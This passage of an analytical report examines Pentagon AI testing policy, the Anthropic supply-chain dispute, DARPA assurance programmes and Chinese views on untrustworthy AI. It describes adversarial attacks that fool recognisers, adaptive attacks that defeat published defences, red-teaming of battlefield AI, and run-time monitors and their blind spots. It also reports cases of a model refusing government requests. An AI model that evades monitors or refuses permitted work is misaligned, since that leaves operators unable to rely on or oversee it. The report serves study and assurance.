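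The section also gave the CDAO 90 days, until 9 April, to establish benchmarks for objectivity as a primary criterion for buying models. The DoD's acquisition chief had 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The CDAO must also bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum.

Engineers use "tuning" to mean further training after a model has learned from a large body of text. Developers use it to make a chatbot follow instructions, refuse some requests or give certain kinds of answer more often. The memorandum does not define ideological tuning, but testers could measure part of what Hegseth asked for. They could ask a model questions with known answers and check whether its errors lean in one political direction. This would be a fair test of combat reliability, because an analyst who gets slanted answers about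 an enemy is worse off.

Developers also use tuning to make models admit uncertainty, so a benchmark that rewarded confident answers could penalise behaviour that a staff officer needs.

In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects friction with companies' ordinary safeguards and suggests that contractors may need to consider separate product lines. If a company sells the military a version with fewer safeguards, its published safety tests describe a different product, so someone has to test the military version.

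Other parts of the memorandum affect testing more directly. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with data sharing, contracting and hiring. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Suppliers should be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release, and the CDAO ranks projects by speed and impact. Hegseth also writes that the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose behaviour does not fully match what people intend.

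The 30-day target is hard to reconcile with the kind of assurance case that CDAO staff recommended in 2025, because such a case is no longer valid once the model changes. If a new model arrives every month, testers who need 299 failure-free trials must complete about ten a day, which leaves no time to analyse them. That pace is possible for image recognition but hardly for flight tests. Automated testing could save some of the time needed for chatbots, but the manual does not cover generative models such as these.

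Hegseth repeated the message on 12 January at SpaceX in Texas. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that he said barriers such as test and evaluation were "now treated as operational risks". He also redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department, and declared "equitable AI" a thing of the past. His definition leaves out traceability, the ability to switch a system off, and the commitment to testing across a system's whole life, although a tester would still need some of these to establish that a system is truthful or secure.

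### Which rules still apply?

Hegseth did not revoke the five principles by name. In October 2026, GAO still described Responsible AI as the DoD's way of implementing them and treated the Pathway's division of duties as current. The Department of the Air Force still listed the Pathway among its policy documents in March. The DoD's web page announcing the principles is now labeled "historical collection", but that is an archive notice and is weak evidence of whether they remain in force.

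Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) criticises the memorandum for omitting ethics but notes that the memorandum does not rescind the preference for "meaningful human control". DoD Directive 3000.09 uses a looser phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". The article warns that commanders may interpret the remaining language differently or ignore it.

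The manual and the directive also remain in force, but they are department rules, so the Barrier Removal Board seems able to waive them. Federal law separately requires realistic operational tests before a major weapon programme can go into full production. No Pentagon board can waive that requirement, but many AI tools are too small to count as major programmes.

The search for obstacles continued in October, when Hegseth told officials to identify regulations that hinder technology adoption and that the department could revise without Congress, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*.

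Oversight of Responsible AI has also moved. The CDAO used to report to the Deputy Secretary, but since August 2025 it has reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board. One official therefore oversees both the office that promotes careful testing and the board that can waive it.

### Lawful use depends on evidence

An "any lawful use" clause prevents a supplier from forbidding uses that the law permits, but it does not change soldiers' duties under the law of war. They must still distinguish military targets from civilians (distinction) and must not launch attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage (proportionality).

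Whether a use is lawful often depends on how well the system works. On the road with 10,000 civilian vehicles, only 32% of the recogniser's alerts are right. A commander who fired on every alert would very probably violate the principle of distinction, while one who used the alerts to decide where to send a scout would not. Lawyers can't make this judgement unless someone has measured how often the alerts are right.

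Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, proposes building such legal questions into the tests. His example for distinction is a convoy of identical pickup trucks, which both civilians and irregular fighters drive. He wants testers to try a system on thousands of ambiguous cases like this. For many of these images, the right answer is that nobody can tell, so testers should also score how often the system reports that it is unsure.

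Proportionality is harder to test. Callahan suggests giving a planning model simulated problems, such as a strike on a command post near a school. Testers would check whether it proposes a smaller munition or a different angle of attack, and whether it ever advises against the strike. Lawyers would have to decide the correct answers, and since they often disagree about what is excessive, the score would measure agreement with the chosen lawyers. Even so, if a model never advised against a strike, that would be a clear warning sign.

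Callahan also wants teams of testers who try to trick systems into breaking the law of war. They would test whether an enemy could fool a system by making civilian objects look like military ones, which the manual does not require. He works for Scale AI, which sells AI evaluation, so he has an interest in more testing. But the company's work with CSIS shows that strategic risk can be partly measured. In a benchmark of foreign-policy scenarios, language models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States and Britain than when advising China, Russia or India.

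### The dispute with Anthropic

The clause was soon tested. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had a DoD contract worth up to $200 million. In February 2026, it asked for two exceptions to military use, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. One was for fully autonomous weapons, because Anthropic considered current models too unreliable for them and a danger to troops and civilians. The other was for mass surveillance of Americans, which it called a violation of fundamental rights.

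The first exception rests on a claim about evidence that testers could in principle prove wrong, but no test could settle the second, which is about rights and the limits of state power.

On 27 February, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the DoD would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The department did so in March under two separate laws. Anthropic sued over both designations and won one case:

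- In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, stresses that the ruling leaves the DoD free to choose another supplier.
- In Washington, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges considered the fear of a model refusing to work during an operation reasonable and did not require any malice on Anthropic's part. The dissenting judge would have required it.

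The appeals court relied partly on cases in which Claude had refused government requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved those problems, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. In October, Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026) reported that Anthropic had asked the court to reconsider.

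On 20 November, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering Emil Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was still a risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic described, so the two sides disagree even about what the company ruled out.

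The department has good arguments about both reliability and authority. A refusal in the middle of an operation is a failure like any other, and testers can count refusals by giving a model a thousand lawful military requests. Commanders, unlike suppliers, answer to elected officials and courts for how they use force.

A supplier's restriction can substitute for missing evidence, much as the limits in an assurance case do. If the DoD removes a supplier's limit on autonomous weapons, it still needs evidence that the model can do the job. By May, xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreements covering classified DoD systems, so the question of whether a model can do the job also applies to suppliers other than Anthropic.

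### Is delay riskier than weak testing?

Hegseth's argument about delay is strongest when troops already face a kind of attack that their current equipment handles badly. For example, if the current defence stops 60% of drones and a new AI-enabled system would stop 80%, a six-month test programme would let 120 more drones through at a rate of 100 drones a month. Reviewers who look only at the failures that testing prevents will overlook these additional drones.

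The 80% is itself a test result, so it could be wrong. If the true figure were 50%, fielding the new system would let ten more drones through each month. Testers can detect a difference this large quickly. Suppose they run 40 trials and accept the system if it stops at least 30 drones. A system that really stops 80% passes about 84% of the time, and one that stops 60% passes about 4% of the time.

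Rare errors take much longer to find. Forty trials with no strike on a friendly aircraft would support only the claim that such strikes happen in fewer than about 7% of uses. Short tests can therefore show that a system is useful in combat but not that it is safe for bystanders. If the DoD shortens all its tests, it will lose evidence about system safety and civilian protection before it loses much evidence about combat reliability.

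Faster targeting also produces more mistakes, even if errors remain rare. AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* reports that Cameron Stanley, the DoD's chief digital and AI officer, said Army training assumes 13 or 14 targets a day for a fire support cell, while US forces executed more than 1,000 a day in Operation Epic Fury. The comparison is loose, since a cell is much smaller than a whole campaign. If 1% of targets are mistakes, 14 targets a day produce about one mistake a week, while 1,000 a day produce ten mistakes a day.

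Critics reject the choice between responsible and effective AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that the two should be considered the same, since testing manages risks and also teaches operators a system's limits. This is mostly right for faults that waste ammunition or hit friendly troops. It is less right where the two goals conflict because a commander can gain militarily by accepting more civilian harm, as with the less strict recogniser that finds four more enemy vehicles but also flags 80 more civilian ones.

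### Ethics or evidence?

The "any lawful use" clause mainly concerns ethics and authority, because it settles who may set limits beyond those in law. The dispute over the ban on ideological tuning is also mostly about values, although the objectivity benchmark would add a measurement. A later administration could reverse both fairly quickly by rewriting contracts and procurement rules.

The waiver board, the 30-day target and the treatment of testing as a barrier affect what evidence is collected. Their effects are harder to undo, because nobody can later collect the data that a skipped test would have produced.

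Hegseth's rejection of "equitable AI" belongs to both categories. He presented it as an ethical correction aimed at DEI, but the equitable principle is also the one that most directly prompts testers to compare error rates between groups, and the minibus example shows why an average is not enough. Testers could still make that comparison without using the word "equitable". The manual still gives them grounds to do so, unless the CDAO's order to align existing guidance removes those grounds.

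### What Congress might add

Congress could write part of the testing regime into law, which the Barrier Removal Board could not waive. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft as largely favourable to autonomous weapons, with an instruction to "maximize uses" of the technology. But the draft would also put Directive 3000.09's review process into statute and set criteria for testing.

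Under the draft, operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system must keep records of how it selected targets. These requirements resemble the responsible, traceable and governable principles, in a form that testers could check. The draft also calls for a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If units report honestly, data from thousands of uses in the field could reveal a rare fault that a few hundred trials would probably miss.

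The draft forbids using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, which addresses strategic risk directly. It doesn't ban AI from nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

DOT&E would have the added job of ensuring that the weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

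In a letter of 21 September, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons expressed concern that agencies had put faster adoption ahead of effective governance. The draft largely follows a bill by Reed and Coons, both Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. House and Senate negotiators were still working on the final text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*, so the testing provisions could still be changed or removed.

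## What have DARPA's assurance programmes produced?

Some of the tests that the DoD wants depend on methods that engineers do not yet have. Manual 5000.101, for instance, leaves out generative AI until test procedures mature. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays companies and universities to work on problems like this, usually years before an armed service could buy the result. Five of its programmes deal directly with assuring AI:

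| Programme | What it aims to produce | Stage by late 2026 | Main purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy | Evidence that vehicles with learned parts are safe, both at design time and in use | Began about 2018; at least one team had moved on to a successor by 2023 | System safety, combat reliability |
| GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) | Defences against broad categories of attack, and tools for testing them | Announced in 2019, wound down in fiscal year 2024 | Combat reliability, some system safety |
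| SABER (Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness) | A team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems to find their weak points | Under way | Combat reliability |
| AIQ (AI Quantified) | Mathematical guarantees of what an AI model can do | Under way | Mainly combat reliability |
| ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) | Scales for the ethical difficulty of a situation and a system's readiness for it | Near the end of its planned 24 months | Civilian protection |

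None of the five has strategic risk as its main aim.

### Assured Autonomy and the taxiing aircraft

DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* sets continual assurance as the programme's goal because a vehicle's learned parts may keep changing after deployment. Engineers provisionally establish at design time that a system is safe and functions correctly, then keep monitoring and updating that judgement while the system is in use.

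The first phase lasted 18 months and ended shortly before January 2020. Teams tried their methods on a Boeing aircraft, an Army off-road vehicle and a Northrop Grumman undersea vehicle, according to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020). The Boeing case is the clearest example of how the methods work together.

Boeing built an experimental system called TaxiNet to keep a plane on the centreline of a runway as it taxis. A camera on the right wing photographs the ground ahead. A neural network uses each picture to estimate the plane's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line, and a hand-written controller uses the two estimates to steer. Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 metres of the line.

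Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, looked for conditions in which TaxiNet broke that rule. The Berkeley researchers did not know which pictures Boeing had used for training, so they could not guess which conditions were missing. They wrote a short program that described a range of times from 6 am to 6 pm, clouds, rain, and starting positions and angles for the plane. Software then drew combinations from that range, and a flight simulator rendered the camera pictures and moved the plane for 30 seconds. Because a run could start up to eight metres off the line, the team relaxed the rule to give the plane ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres, after which it had to stay there.

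In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the rule only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the plane left the runway altogether. The team then worked out why:

- TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim.
- It veered off between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway. The airport map showed another runway crossing there, which hid the painted markings.
- It did badly on clear afternoons, which was odd because it did very well at noon, the brightest time. The researchers noticed that the plane's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

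They also reran the failures, giving the controller the plane's true position instead of the network's estimates. Every run met the rule, so the network was responsible for all the failures.

Next, the team retrained the network on pictures from the same range of conditions, keeping the training set the same size as Boeing's:

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the rule | Runs that left the runway |
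|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly drawn conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra pictures of the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version handled the crossing better but did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. The researchers also tried a simpler repair, adding pictures of the crossing to an existing training set and training a little longer, but the share of successful runs fell from 82% to 73%. This is a good reason to repeat all the tests after each retraining, including those for conditions the retraining was not supposed to affect.

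Fremont and colleagues stress that TaxiNet is a simple prototype not intended for deployment, and that a 14% failure rate is clearly too high for a safety-critical system. The percentages also depend on the conditions they chose. An airfield with no crossing runway, used only at noon, would produce far fewer failures. The search gave Boeing a list of conditions in which nobody should rely on the network, which could be included directly in the limits of an assurance case.

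### Monitors that take over

Testing had found faults, but retraining had not removed them all. A team led by Collins Aerospace therefore built a system around the network to catch its mistakes while the plane was moving, a method called run-time assurance. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains that aviation rules require engineers to show that software does what its requirements demand and nothing else. Nobody can trace a network's numerical settings back to a requirement, so engineers cannot rule out unintended behaviour in the network, but they can stop it from affecting the plane.

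The Collins design estimates the plane's distance from the centreline in three conventional ways: by adding up GPS velocity readings, by finding the painted line in the camera picture with ordinary edge detection, and by adding up acceleration readings. A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager compares that estimate and the predicted stopping point with the edge of the safe area, then lets the plane carry on, slows it or stops it. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids needless stops on the runway. Another monitor checks whether the current picture resembles the training data, so that the plane can return to normal speed after an intervention.

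The selector and the contingency manager are small enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification in every case the specification covers. Software generated both modules from formal specifications, along with a proof of correctness. The team then used another tool to combine the proofs and the overall design into an assurance argument.

To test the arrangement, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. At four in the afternoon, it ran a network trained only on morning pictures, and the monitors intervened to keep the plane safe. DARPA also says that in an exercise with a small real aircraft, the assurance software steered round an obstacle and stopped the plane when the camera feed was noisy or blocked. These demonstrations are encouraging, but neither account gives the number of trials, so they do not show how often the monitors fail.

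The proof covers the logic but not the accuracy of the sensors. If an enemy jams GPS and rain hides the painted line, only the acceleration readings are left. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in those readings produces a position error that grows with the square of time and reaches 1.5 metres, Boeing's whole allowance, after about 17 seconds.

Run-time assurance also needs a simple way to check the network's answer, and Cofer asked whether engineers could always find one. They can for taxiing, because GPS gives an independent estimate of the plane's position. A target recogniser has no such check, because nothing simpler than the recogniser can determine whether a truck belongs to an army. Monitors could keep an armed drone inside its permitted area, or stop it when its images look unfamiliar, but they could not detect that it had picked the wrong truck. The method is therefore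 better suited to system safety than to civilian protection.

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) treats the safety of a taxiing plane as a matter of reliability. The aim is to keep the plane from running off the side of the runway, and any deviation of two metres or more counts as a failure. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead tries to prove properties of the whole loop of camera, network, controller and plane. The network has 24 layers and is too large to analyse easily, so the method works out what the network's outputs must be like for the plane to stay safe. It also simplifies the plane's movement into discrete steps, and its conclusions apply to a real plane only as far as that simplification does.

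### What followed Assured Autonomy

The second phase moved on to avoiding collisions in the air. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a demonstration in which a neural network proposed a route around another aircraft while a conventional planner prepared a backup. Monitors predicted where each route would lead and chose between them. One test used a deliberately defective network.

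A formal check of Boeing's collision-avoidance network confirmed the engineers' expectation that it would always turn away when both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. The check also found that the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, a case that random tests might have missed.

Cofer thought engineers could make progress on networks with a few numerical inputs, or on ones whose failure would do little harm, but that image networks would remain a challenge wherever the highest levels of assurance are necessary. This challenge applies to target recognisers, which are image networks whose mistakes can kill people.

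There is little evidence that Assured Autonomy reached a fielded military system. Sandeep Neema, who managed the programme, said after the first phase that important work remained before real-world deployment. In May 2022 the DoD's operational test office listed the programme among the projects on its website (DOT&E, *Assured Autonomy*, 2022), which suggests interest but does not show that the military used it. DARPA made the tools public, and Collins later proposed formal methods to Europe's civil aviation regulator as a way to meet some of its machine-learning requirements, so civil aircraft may benefit before weapons do. The programme's total cost is hard to establish, but SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)* reports $2.02 million for the research institute's own part.

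DARPA has since turned to systems that combine learning with explicit rules, which are easier to check. Collins was working on one such programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, by 2023. DARPA is asking participants in a newer one, CLARA, for open-source software that combines machine learning with automated reasoning, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*.

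### GARD and the trouble with testing defences

DARPA set up GARD to defend models against enemies who try to deceive them. DARPA (2019) illustrated the problem with a well-known demonstration in which small changes to a stop sign made a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph limit. Most defences at the time worked only against the particular attack they were designed for. GARD was meant to develop defences against whole categories of attack and a theory of why machine-learning models are vulnerable.

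Researchers first had to find out whether a defence worked, which proved very hard. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reported that most papers proposing defences were quickly shown to be wrong. The usual mistake is to test a defence against old attacks that weren't designed to defeat it. A serious evaluator uses an adaptive attack, which is designed to get round the defence by someone who knows how it works.

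Testing a defence with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to that defence, is not enough if the people who built it also design the attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences, whose inventors had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and the paper concluded that this kind of attack cannot be automated.

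GARD's most visible products are tools for such testing, which DARPA (2021) released to the public:

- Armory is a virtual testbed in which researchers run a defence against known attacks and vary the scenario.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library of attacks and defences that existed before GARD, which the programme extended.
- APRICOT is a set of images for studying printed patches that fool software for detecting objects.
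- A collection of "test dummies" from Google Research contains defences with known flaws, so that beginners can practise finding them.

The Armory testbed makes results repeatable and reliably identifies weak defences with little effort. But if Tramèr and colleagues are right, a defence that passes its tests still needs to be tested by a skilled person trying to break it. Bruce Draper, who then managed GARD, likened the open approach to cryptography, where experts trust a method because many people have publicly tried and failed to break it. The comparison suits general methods better than weapons, because a military that publishes the recogniser it uses also helps its enemies.

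### Proof instead of attack

Certified robustness means proving that no attack up to a given size can change a model's answer, which avoids the need for a clever attacker to test it. For example, an invented model with two inputs, a and b, answers "tank" when 3a − 2b is above zero and "bus" otherwise. For a picture with a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, the result is 1.8. If an attacker can shift each input by at most 0.2, the result can fall by at most 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.0, to 0.8, so the answer remains "tank". If the attacker can shift each input by 0.4, the result could fall to −0.2, so the answer can't be certified against attacks of that size.

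Engineers can work out the range of possible values at each layer of a real network in turn, but the ranges tend to become wider than necessary from layer to layer. The proof may then fail for a picture even though no attacker could change the network's answer. Patches are even harder to handle, because the proof has to cover every place where an enemy might stick one.

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) presented the first certified defence against adversarial patches. The paper found that simple attacks easily broke most existing patch defences, which clean up the image before the model receives it. A certified defence cannot be broken in this way, but its proof does not cover patches larger than it assumes, or other changes to the image such as snow.

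Certificates could also protect civilians, if testers certify pictures of buses as well as pictures of tanks.

The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024, when the programme wound down, and nothing for 2025. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said the programme had built state-of-the-art defences and passed some of its tools to the CDAO, which could adapt them for military use. Neither the article nor DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, reports how often the defences withstand adaptive attacks. This is the clearest handover from any of the five programmes, but the CDAO is an office that spreads technology around the DoD, and there is no public sign that any fielded system uses the defences.

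### SABER takes the attack to the field

GARD's researchers mostly worked on models in isolation. DARPA now says that laboratory demonstrations may be a poor guide to operations, because the researchers have complete control over the data and full access to the model. In an invented example, an altered object fools a recogniser in 90% of laboratory trials. In the field, it also has to be in the camera's view at a suitable angle (a 50% chance), still work after the drone compresses the picture (60%) and get past the crew (40%), so the attack succeeds in about 11% of attempts. The success rate in the field could also be higher than in the laboratory, because an enemy can attack parts of the system that a laboratory study leaves out.

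SABER uses red-teaming, in which a friendly team plays the enemy. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* reports that DARPA wants to create a model AI red team, with its own tools and skills, to assess autonomous air and ground systems that the armed forces could field within one to three years. These systems are much closer to service than TaxiNet was. The red team could give testers the ability to attack a model inside a complete weapon, which Manual 5000.101 assumes they already have.

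DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) limits the programme to discriminative AI, meaning models that sort or recognise things, and excludes large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Attacks on the computer environment in which a model runs are in scope. Excluding language models keeps the task manageable, but the DoD is now buying chatbots quickly, and their weaknesses need a different kind of red team.

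In February 2026, BAE Systems received a $3.9 million SABER contract to develop techniques and tools for assessing AI-enabled battlefield systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). That contract is the latest public news of SABER, and no test results have appeared. Detailed results may never be published, since a list of successful attacks on a weapon would help an enemy. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to judge whether SABER works.

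### AIQ and what a guarantee would mean

AIQ deals with the generative models that SABER leaves out. In its call for proposals, DARPA states that no methods yet exist to guarantee what an AI system can and cannot do, or when and why its abilities will appear. The programme will test the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement, can provide these guarantees. The New Jersey Institute of Technology's summary for its researchers, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, explains that some teams work on theory while others test the theory on real models at scale. According to GrantExec's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, the guarantees are supposed to cover specific problems first, then classes of problems, and finally "natural" classes.

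Standard statistics can already put an upper limit on a model's error rate. Suppose a model answers 600 independent questions and gets 90% right. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a score on n questions is more than e above the true rate is at most exp(−2ne²). With n = 600 and e = 0.05, that chance is just under 5%. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model's true rate on such questions is above 85%, which means an error rate below 15%.

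The guarantee holds only for questions drawn in the same way as the test. A staff officer in a crisis will ask a different mixture. If the model's error rate on each kind of question stays the same, and no kind is more than k times as common in the crisis as it was in the test, then the overall error rate can rise by at most a factor of k:

> error in use = Σ qᵢeᵢ ≤ k Σ pᵢeᵢ = k × error in the test

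Here pᵢ is the share of questions of kind i in the test, qᵢ is their share in use, and eᵢ is the error rate on that kind. With k = 3, the bound of 15% becomes 45%, which is still a guarantee but nearly useless. If the officer asks a kind of question that the test did not include, k is infinite and there is no guarantee. A better theory would have to explain how a model's performance on one kind of problem limits its performance on another, and nobody has explained this.

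Patrick Shafto, who speaks for the programme, presented *Combining theory and benchmarks* at a machine-learning conference in 2026. In the abstract, he described the evaluation of AI models as almost entirely empirical, with "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". He promised to review the first year's progress and point out promising directions, which suggests that the programme was still some way from a result that testers could use.

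Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced a $3.7 million contract for the software company to lead AIQ's test and evaluation and build a toolkit called MAGNET. AIQ could in principle serve any of the four purposes, since a mathematical guarantee can cover friendly losses or civilian deaths as easily as hits. So far DARPA has been interested in capability, which mostly means whether the model does its task.

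### ASIMOV and ethical difficulty

ASIMOV is the only one of the five programmes that starts from ethics. DARPA asked for proposals in January 2024 and had awarded seven contracts by December, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing* reports that one, awarded to the company CoVar, is worth $8 million. Another went to Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales.

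The teams are to produce benchmarks for the ethical difficulty of a situation and for how ready an autonomous system is to act in it. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, compares the intended result to Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from the 1970s that officials still use to describe a technology's maturity. The programme starts from the DoD's five ethical principles, and its intended users are developmental and operational testers.

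One simple way to measure ethical difficulty would be to show many scenarios to a panel of officers and military lawyers and count how often they disagree. Imagine that 20 of them consider what the invented target recogniser should do:

| Invented scenario | Would allow a strike | Would refuse | Difficulty (size of the minority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tank alone in a desert | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| A tank beside a road with light civilian traffic | 16 | 4 | 20% |
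| A rocket launcher firing from a clinic's car park | 11 | 9 | 45% |
| A marked ambulance with no sign of misuse | 0 | 20 | 0% |

The ambulance case is ethically as easy as the lone tank, because everyone agrees that striking the ambulance would be wrong. But it may be technically much harder if the recogniser confuses ambulances with troop carriers in fog. A useful benchmark has to separate ethical from technical difficulty, or a failure to recognise ambulances will look like difficulty with a moral dilemma. The panel is also a problem, because twenty officers from one country may agree with one another and still be wrong.

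Readiness scales have another weakness when applied to learned systems. It is fairly safe to assume that a human officer who handles hard cases well can also handle easy ones, but the same assumption is unsafe for a neural network. TaxiNet steered well at noon and badly a few hours later in equally clear weather, because of a shadow that no pilot would have noticed. A recogniser could likewise pass a test with the launcher at the clinic and fail on an ordinary ambulance. Testers would have to report results for each kind of scenario, including easy ones, because a single readiness level would hide the failures that matter most to civilians.

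ASIMOV is planned to last 24 months, so contracts from late 2024 should end around the close of 2026. No benchmark or test result appears to be public yet, and there is no sign that a test office has adopted one. Since the programme began, Hegseth has rejected "equitable AI", although "equitable" is one of the five principles on which ASIMOV is based. The work on distinguishing lawful from unlawful strikes would still fit his emphasis on lawful use. The offices that will decide whether to fund turning it into a standard test now have orders to test faster.

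## What do Chinese military researchers say makes AI untrustworthy?

Much of what outsiders know about Chinese military researchers' concerns with AI comes from two American surveys of Chinese-language articles. DARPA, by contrast, publishes its calls for proposals, which show the weaknesses of AI that the Pentagon's researchers want to fix.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published Bresnick's survey in June 2024. He searched CNKI, a database of millions of Chinese papers, for articles from 2020 to 2022. Their titles or abstracts had to pair "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability", or pair "artificial intelligence" with "weapon". The search returned about 250 articles, according to a podcast interview about the survey, *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick*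 (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024). Bresnick read in full the 130 that were relevant to military AI, then studied 59 that discussed obstacles to fielding it. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, defence industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and civilian university academics wrote 12. Most of the other 11 listed no affiliation.

The survey by Wang and colleagues, published in March 2026 by the American research organisation RAND, covers more than 100 journal articles and news pieces from January 2024 to July 2025. Wang and colleagues started with a few journals and added others in which PLA researchers often publish, for a total of 16. They also searched news media by keyword, including *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper. Many journals do not offer full texts online, so they sometimes worked from abstracts or summaries.

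Neither survey counts how many articles raise each worry, so the surveys are good evidence of the range of concerns but not of how common each one is.

### Faults in the machine

Bresnick sorts the complaints about current AI into six categories and gives the most examples for explainability. A system is explainable if people can tell why it gave a particular answer. Some authors call poor explainability one of the main bottlenecks in AI, and others expect commanders to distrust recommendations they cannot understand. Two articles warn against using poorly explainable algorithms in nuclear command or early warning.

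The Chinese term 可解释性 can mean either "explainability" or "interpretability". Engineers writing in English often use "interpretability" for a model simple enough to follow directly, and "explainability" for an account of a model's behaviour produced afterwards. A researcher who asks for 可解释性 could want either. The two offer different assurance, because an account produced afterwards can be plausible but wrong.

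The researchers fear that people may not be able to control AI systems completely, and that losing control could lead to escalation. One article argues that unreliable weapons could make war between great powers more likely. The researchers also link unpredictability to accidents, because soldiers cannot guard against behaviour they do not expect.

Robustness is the heading closest to the concerns of the American test manual. Neural networks trained on too little data perform badly in new conditions, and adversarial samples can deceive them. The Chinese article that Bresnick cites on bias is about intelligence systems, whose misjudgements and false alarms could threaten strategic stability, whereas in American debates bias often means unfairness to groups of people.

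Several of these faults come from problems with the data. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and some authors complain that exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the PLA still keeps some of its data on paper. Wang and colleagues found similar complaints in the later articles, especially about underwater sensing and complex air combat.

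Even combat would not supply clean data because, as some of the researchers Bresnick cites point out, confusion and enemy deception make it hard to label what sensors record. Bad labels distort test results as well as training. Suppose a tenth of the labels in a test set are wrong at random, with some burnt-out civilian trucks labelled military and some military ones labelled civilian. A perfect recogniser would score only 90%. One that is right 95% of the time would score 86%, because its answer would match the label in 90% of the cases it got right and 10% of the cases it got wrong.

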